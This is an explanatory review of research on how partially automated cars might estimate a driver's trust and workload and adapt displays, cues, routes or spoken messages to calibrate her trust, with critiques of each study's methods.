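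1. Sensors record where the driver looks, what she does with the controls and perhaps her heart rate.
2. Software estimates her trust and load from these signals.
3. The software chooses what to show or say, which may be nothing.
4. The sensors record her response, and the software updates its estimate.

Adapting the display to the driver helps only if the car's estimate of her trust and load is fairly accurate. If the software misclassifies a careful driver as overloaded, it will remove the display while she is using it.

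### Estimating what the car cannot see

Engineers often describe such a loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It is a decision process because the system makes a series of choices, each of which affects what happens next. It is partially observable because the system can't observe the driver's trust and load directly and has to infer them from indirect evidence. It is Markov because the next state depends only on the present state and choice.

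The designer has to specify how each choice changes the hidden states, how likely each clue is in each state, and how good or bad each state is. A program then works out a policy, a rule that gives the best choice for every estimate the system might have of the hidden states.

The estimate is a set of probabilities. Suppose the system puts the chance that our driver's load is high at 30%, and that drivers' gaze is scattered 60% of the time under high load and 20% of the time under low load. If her gaze is scattered now, the chance of high load becomes:

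(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 56%

A second scattered reading would raise it to 79% if it were independent of the first, but readings taken a fraction of a second apart usually aren't independent.

### Boxes on or boxes off

*Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Akash, Jain and Misu, 2020) presents an early model for adapting what a car tells the driver to that driver's trust and load. The car is a hands-off Level 2 vehicle in a city, and the system's only choice is whether to draw augmented-reality boxes around the vehicles and pedestrians in view. Akash and colleagues expected the boxes to support trust but add load.

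Sixteen people aged 18 to 30 supervised a simulated car on eight short drives to provide data for the model. The drives covered every combination of light or heavy traffic, pedestrians or none, and boxes or none. Participants could take over by braking, and the car resumed when they released the brake. Eye tracking failed or was too poor for six of them, so the model uses data from the other ten, covering 240 junctions.

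In the model, trust and load are each either high or low. The model estimates trust only from whether the driver leaves the car in control, and load only from whether she is looking at the road, a vehicle, a pedestrian, the pavement or something else. Trust and load can each affect the other from one moment to the next, so this model, unlike the Jeevanandam and Jain model, can represent the third link of the account.

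In most conditions, the estimated chance of high trust fell faster without the boxes and ended up equal or lower. The chance of high load ended up equal or higher with them. Akash and colleagues then set rewards for trust that matched the car's reliability:

| | Low reliability | Medium reliability | High reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| High trust | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Later rewards count for less. A reward one second away is worth about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away less than 1%. The resulting policy looks roughly like this:

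| Reliability | Boxes when there are no pedestrians | Boxes when there are pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Low | On | On |
| Medium | On only if trust and load are both low | Sometimes on even if load is high |
| High | On only if load is low | Sometimes on even if load is high |

So the policy hides the boxes from a driver under high cognitive load when the junction is quiet and the car is driving reasonably well. Akash and colleagues suspect that it keeps the boxes on around pedestrians because these scenes feel riskier and trust would drop if the boxes disappeared.

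### What the model counts as load, trust and reliability

The fitting program found two patterns of gaze, and Akash and colleagues labelled the more scattered one "high workload". They measured scatter by entropy, which is highest when gaze is spread evenly over the five categories. In the high-workload pattern, people looked more at pedestrians, the pavement and other parts of the scene. But people can look at pedestrians only when pedestrians are present, and a coloured box round one is bound to draw their gaze. The finding that pedestrians and boxes raise load may therefore show only that they change where people look. A driver who checks the pavement at a busy junction is arguably supervising well. The model used no load ratings or detection-response task, which could have shown whether load itself rose. It also treats each video frame, 25 a second, as a new observation, so one long look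 at a pedestrian counts many times.

The trust state has a similar problem. In the fitted model, a driver with low trust always takes over and a driver with high trust almost never does, so "trust" is nearly the same as reliance. The two can differ a good deal, as in the video experiment by Ayoub and colleagues, where people's trust ratings followed the car's accuracy but their choices about taking over did not.

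"Reliability" is even further from its usual meaning. In the model, a car is highly reliable if it stops more than 15 metres before the stop line, and unreliable if it stops within five metres of the line or crosses it. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles a measure of how aggressively the car drives. A car that stops four metres short of the line is no less reliable than one that stops 16 metres short, but the reward classes a driver who trusts the first car as overtrusting.

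The policy for low reliability is also odd. It turns the boxes on, although the reward penalises high trust in those conditions and Akash and colleagues say the boxes keep trust high there. They explain that the boxes let the driver make an informed decision, but the reward has no term for informed decisions.

The reward has no term for load either, so the policy reduces load only where it would interfere with the right level of trust. Suppose the boxes raise the chance that trust matches reliability from 60% to 70%, but also raise the chance of high load from 30% to 60%. If the reward counts only trust, its average rises from 0.2 to 0.4, so the boxes should be on. If high load also carries a penalty, the boxes should be off once that penalty exceeds about 0.67. Someone has to decide how bad high load is compared with misplaced trust, because this can't be determined from the data.

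Akash and colleagues left testing the policy on drivers to later work. They also fitted one model to everybody. Avetisyan and Ayoub (2023), in *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*, sorted simulator drivers into believers, oscillators and disbelievers by how their trust changed over eight takeover requests. A policy based on the average of such groups might suit none of them very well.

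### Loops tested on people

A closely related policy has been tested, though not in a car. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020), people searched simulated buildings for gunmen while a robot advised them to wear light or heavy armour. The software inferred trust from whether they followed the advice and load from how long they took to respond, then varied how much information the robot gave them. The human-robot teams could do better when this amount adapted to the person than when it stayed fixed.

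That task suits an adaptive system much better than driving does. A search took three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy armour, and meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds. Light armour was therefore faster on average whenever the chance of gunmen was below 20%, which gives a clear standard for when to accept the advice. The robot also waited for a decision, whereas a Level 2 car keeps moving while the driver reads and carries on with its plan unless she stops it.

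Azevedo-Sa (2020) came closer to driving, with a framework for Level 3 cars that detects when a driver's trust is miscalibrated, then encourages her if it is too low or warns her if it is too high. The framework cut average miscalibration time by about 40%. This is encouraging, but the figure doesn't measure needless takeovers, and a Level 3 driver doesn't have to divide her attention between the message and the road.

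More recent work has mostly improved the estimates. Jeevanandam and Jain's estimator forecast takeovers up to a minute ahead, but they leave its use in a closed loop to future work. Of the ten earlier methods they list for estimating people's mental states, only the one from the armour experiment covers both trust and load. Another estimates load on real roads from how people steer and brake, which would be little use for our driver because the car does both.

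### Reading the body

Signals from the body might replace gaze and takeovers as evidence. Stapel, Gentner and Happee tested this in *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation* (2022), with 30 people on 83 km of Dutch roads. The participants drove a Toyota Corolla with and without its driver support, and squeezed a sensor with their thumb whenever they felt at risk. As they drove, the researchers recorded their heart rate, pupil size and skin conductance, which rises when people sweat.

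Skin conductance responded most clearly to perceived risk when averaged over many events, but in more than half of the events it was indistinguishable from its normal level. Heart rate and pupil size increased only in a few kinds of event, mainly hard braking.

The researchers then trained a neural network to recognise risky events from ten seconds of all three signals. On data held back from training, it detected 59% of the risky events and correctly classed 64% of the calm periods as calm. If one period in 20 were risky, then in 1,000 periods the network would flag about 29 of the 50 risky ones and about 345 of the 950 calm ones. More than nine in ten flags would be false alarms, so a car that offered reassurance at every flag would mostly be reassuring people who weren't worried.

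The signal may look weak partly because the record of when people felt at risk was inaccurate. Half of the participants sometimes forgot to squeeze the sensor, and half sometimes squeezed it late. A better record might reveal a stronger signal, but the signal would not arrive any sooner. When drivers braked hard, the skin response peaked only about 1.25 seconds before the braking did, so a driver would probably already be intervening by the time the car could detect her worry.

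These drives also show that a system could badly misjudge drivers' trust if it inferred it from every intervention. The drivers' steering conflicted with the car's about three times a minute, yet they rated their trust in the automation at 65% on average. The number of conflicts had no clear relationship with trust, although a moderate one could have gone undetected with fewer than 30 people.

### Prompting people whose choices look wrong

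A simpler system could avoid estimating trust continuously and act only when a person's behaviour looks mistaken. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) defines overtrust as leaving a job to the automation when the person would do it better, and undertrust as doing the job oneself when the automation would do it better. The system can detect whether the person or the automation is doing the job, so it only has to determine which would do it better.

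They tested the overtrust rule in an online experiment. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, they chose between an automatic inspection and inspecting a picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time until a storm began at the sixth checkpoint, and 50% of the time after that. Participants who inspected the pictures themselves during the storm were right about 86% of the time. A meter on the screen always showed how reliable the automatic inspection was.

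Four of the five groups also received a cue if they chose the automatic inspection in the storm after already having done so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. The cues had very different effects on how often people inspected the pictures themselves:

| Cue | Good weather | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% |
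| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% |

The message was "This choice might not be a good idea." People who got no cue hardly changed their behaviour, even though the meter showed the fall in reliability. The group with the message also distinguished damaged from undamaged road better in the storm (d′ of 0.92, compared with 0.38 without a cue). Its accuracy was 72%, compared with 60% without a cue, but accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups.

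The message may not have changed anyone's trust, because people could simply have obeyed it. It was also good advice on average, since the researchers had made the automation perform worse than the person. To give advice that good, a car would have to predict that it was about to handle the roadworks worse than its driver would, and Carsten and Martens doubt that cars can assess themselves that well. The analysis also covers only 116 of the 194 participants. Most of the others had flown too far off course to finish, so those who remained may not be typical.

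The rule for undertrust is more relevant to needless interventions, because it would identify a driver who takes over from a car that is driving better than she would. The experiment didn't test this rule. On real roads it would often flag drivers who took over for reasons other than distrust, since most of the takeovers that Wang and Zhou recorded were for turns, stops and lane changes. A driver leaving at the next exit doesn't need to be told that the car would have stayed in its lane. Okamura and Yamada suggest adjusting the rule for how much a person wants to do the task herself, but the system would then have to estimate that too.

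*Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) found that feedback about trust calibration, a prompt of this general kind, did not help people use automated advice more accurately. Giving them more information about the automation did help, and it also improved their ratings of workload. If information can lower load, there is less reason to limit it. But that may depend on having time to read it, and drivers often don't have the time that people weighing up advice usually do.

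### Changing the route or the driving instead

The way a car drives can also influence trust. In the model with the boxes, the chance of high trust stayed very high when the car stopped early, whether the boxes were on or off. At least in that simulator, the car's driving seems to have mattered more than the display.

Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2022), in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, had the car take the driver's trust into account when choosing its route. They first showed 100 people online videos of an automated car approaching a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming lorry, and asked whether they would take over and how much they trusted the car. They used the answers to fit a POMDP in which trust is a hidden variable that affects whether the driver takes over. The planner received a reward of three points when the car handled a pedestrian by itself, two for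 an obstacle, one for a lorry and none if the driver took over. It received five for an empty stretch of road.

The planner that accounted for trust chose a route with the lorry first, then an empty stretch, the obstacle and finally the pedestrian. A planner that ignored trust chose a route with the pedestrian first and the lorry last. Eleven people drove each route in a simulator where the car handled everything safely, so, judged by outcome, every takeover was unnecessary. Those on the route planned for trust took over less often and scored significantly higher. Both routes contained the same kinds of event, so a higher score could come only from fewer takeovers.

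This is rare evidence that a change in the car can reduce needless interventions, although other differences between the two roads could have contributed. The order of events probably worked because people had watched the car succeed before they met the pedestrian. Since the car never failed, their extra trust was justified. If the car sometimes failed to stop for pedestrians, the same order would leave drivers most relaxed just before they might need to intervene.

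The model's predictions about takeovers are less convincing. It gives the chance that a driver takes over as:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(b·s + (1 − b)·f))

Here b is her belief that the car will cope, and s and f are the points for success and failure. Failing to handle a pedestrian loses nine points, so a driver who is 90% sure of the car should take over 14% of the time, and one who is 70% sure should take over 65% of the time. For the lorry, success earns one point and failure loses none. Even a driver who is certain the car will cope should take over 27% of the time, but none of the 22 drivers did.

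A car on a real journey can rarely choose the order in which it meets hazards, and choosing a route to increase trust may lengthen the trip. When Sheng and colleagues planned only for trust at the destination, the best route was longer than the shortest one. Their planner also did not account for the driver's load.

### Asking the driver

If a car can't infer what the driver is thinking, it could ask her. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) examines cars that use language models to hold such conversations, mainly at Level 3. In one example, a car approaching roadworks asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. She glances up and replies that she is ready, but she may only have done as the car asked, without understanding the scene.

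The question has therefore changed the behaviour the car is meant to measure. Software trained on what attentive drivers look at unprompted may wrongly classify a prompted glance as a sign of understanding. Feng suggests that engineers could sometimes fix this by retraining the software with data that include what the car had just told or asked the driver. They would also have to test it on new ways of prompting, not just on new drivers.

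Asking also takes time. At 110 km/h, a six-second question and answer would use up about 180 of the 300 metres before the cones. For Feng, a question is worth asking only if the answer is likely to help the driving decision more than the lost time and attention hurt it. The car also needs a safe plan in case the driver doesn't answer or answers unclearly.

Conversation might distort trust too. A driver who gets good route advice from a voice may start to trust the steering as well, because the same voice appears to control it. A smooth explanation after a driving mistake might restore her trust before the car has become better at driving. Feng presents these as possibilities to test, not findings.

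Talking to the driver may be more useful when the driver has too little to do. Feng cites a 2026 test-track study by Cockram and colleagues in which conversation with a language model changed how sleepy the drivers felt and how engaged they appeared. Whether it made them better at taking over remains unresolved. Even if it did, the car would have to stop talking before the driver's load increased, for example before roadworks.

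*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) studied when a car's voice should keep quiet. The 41 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and rode as passengers in a fully automated car while they watched the road, did a task on a phone or watched a video. In one condition, the car announced every event immediately. In the other, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing. Participants found the selective voice more appropriate and much less disruptive, but their trust did not differ between the two conditions.

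The selective voice didn't have to estimate anyone's state, because the researchers assigned the activities and decided in advance what the car would do in each situation. The result is therefore closer to an upper limit on what good timing can achieve than to a test of whether a car can time its messages well. Passengers can also wait 20 seconds for a message, whereas our driver would reach the cones in 10.
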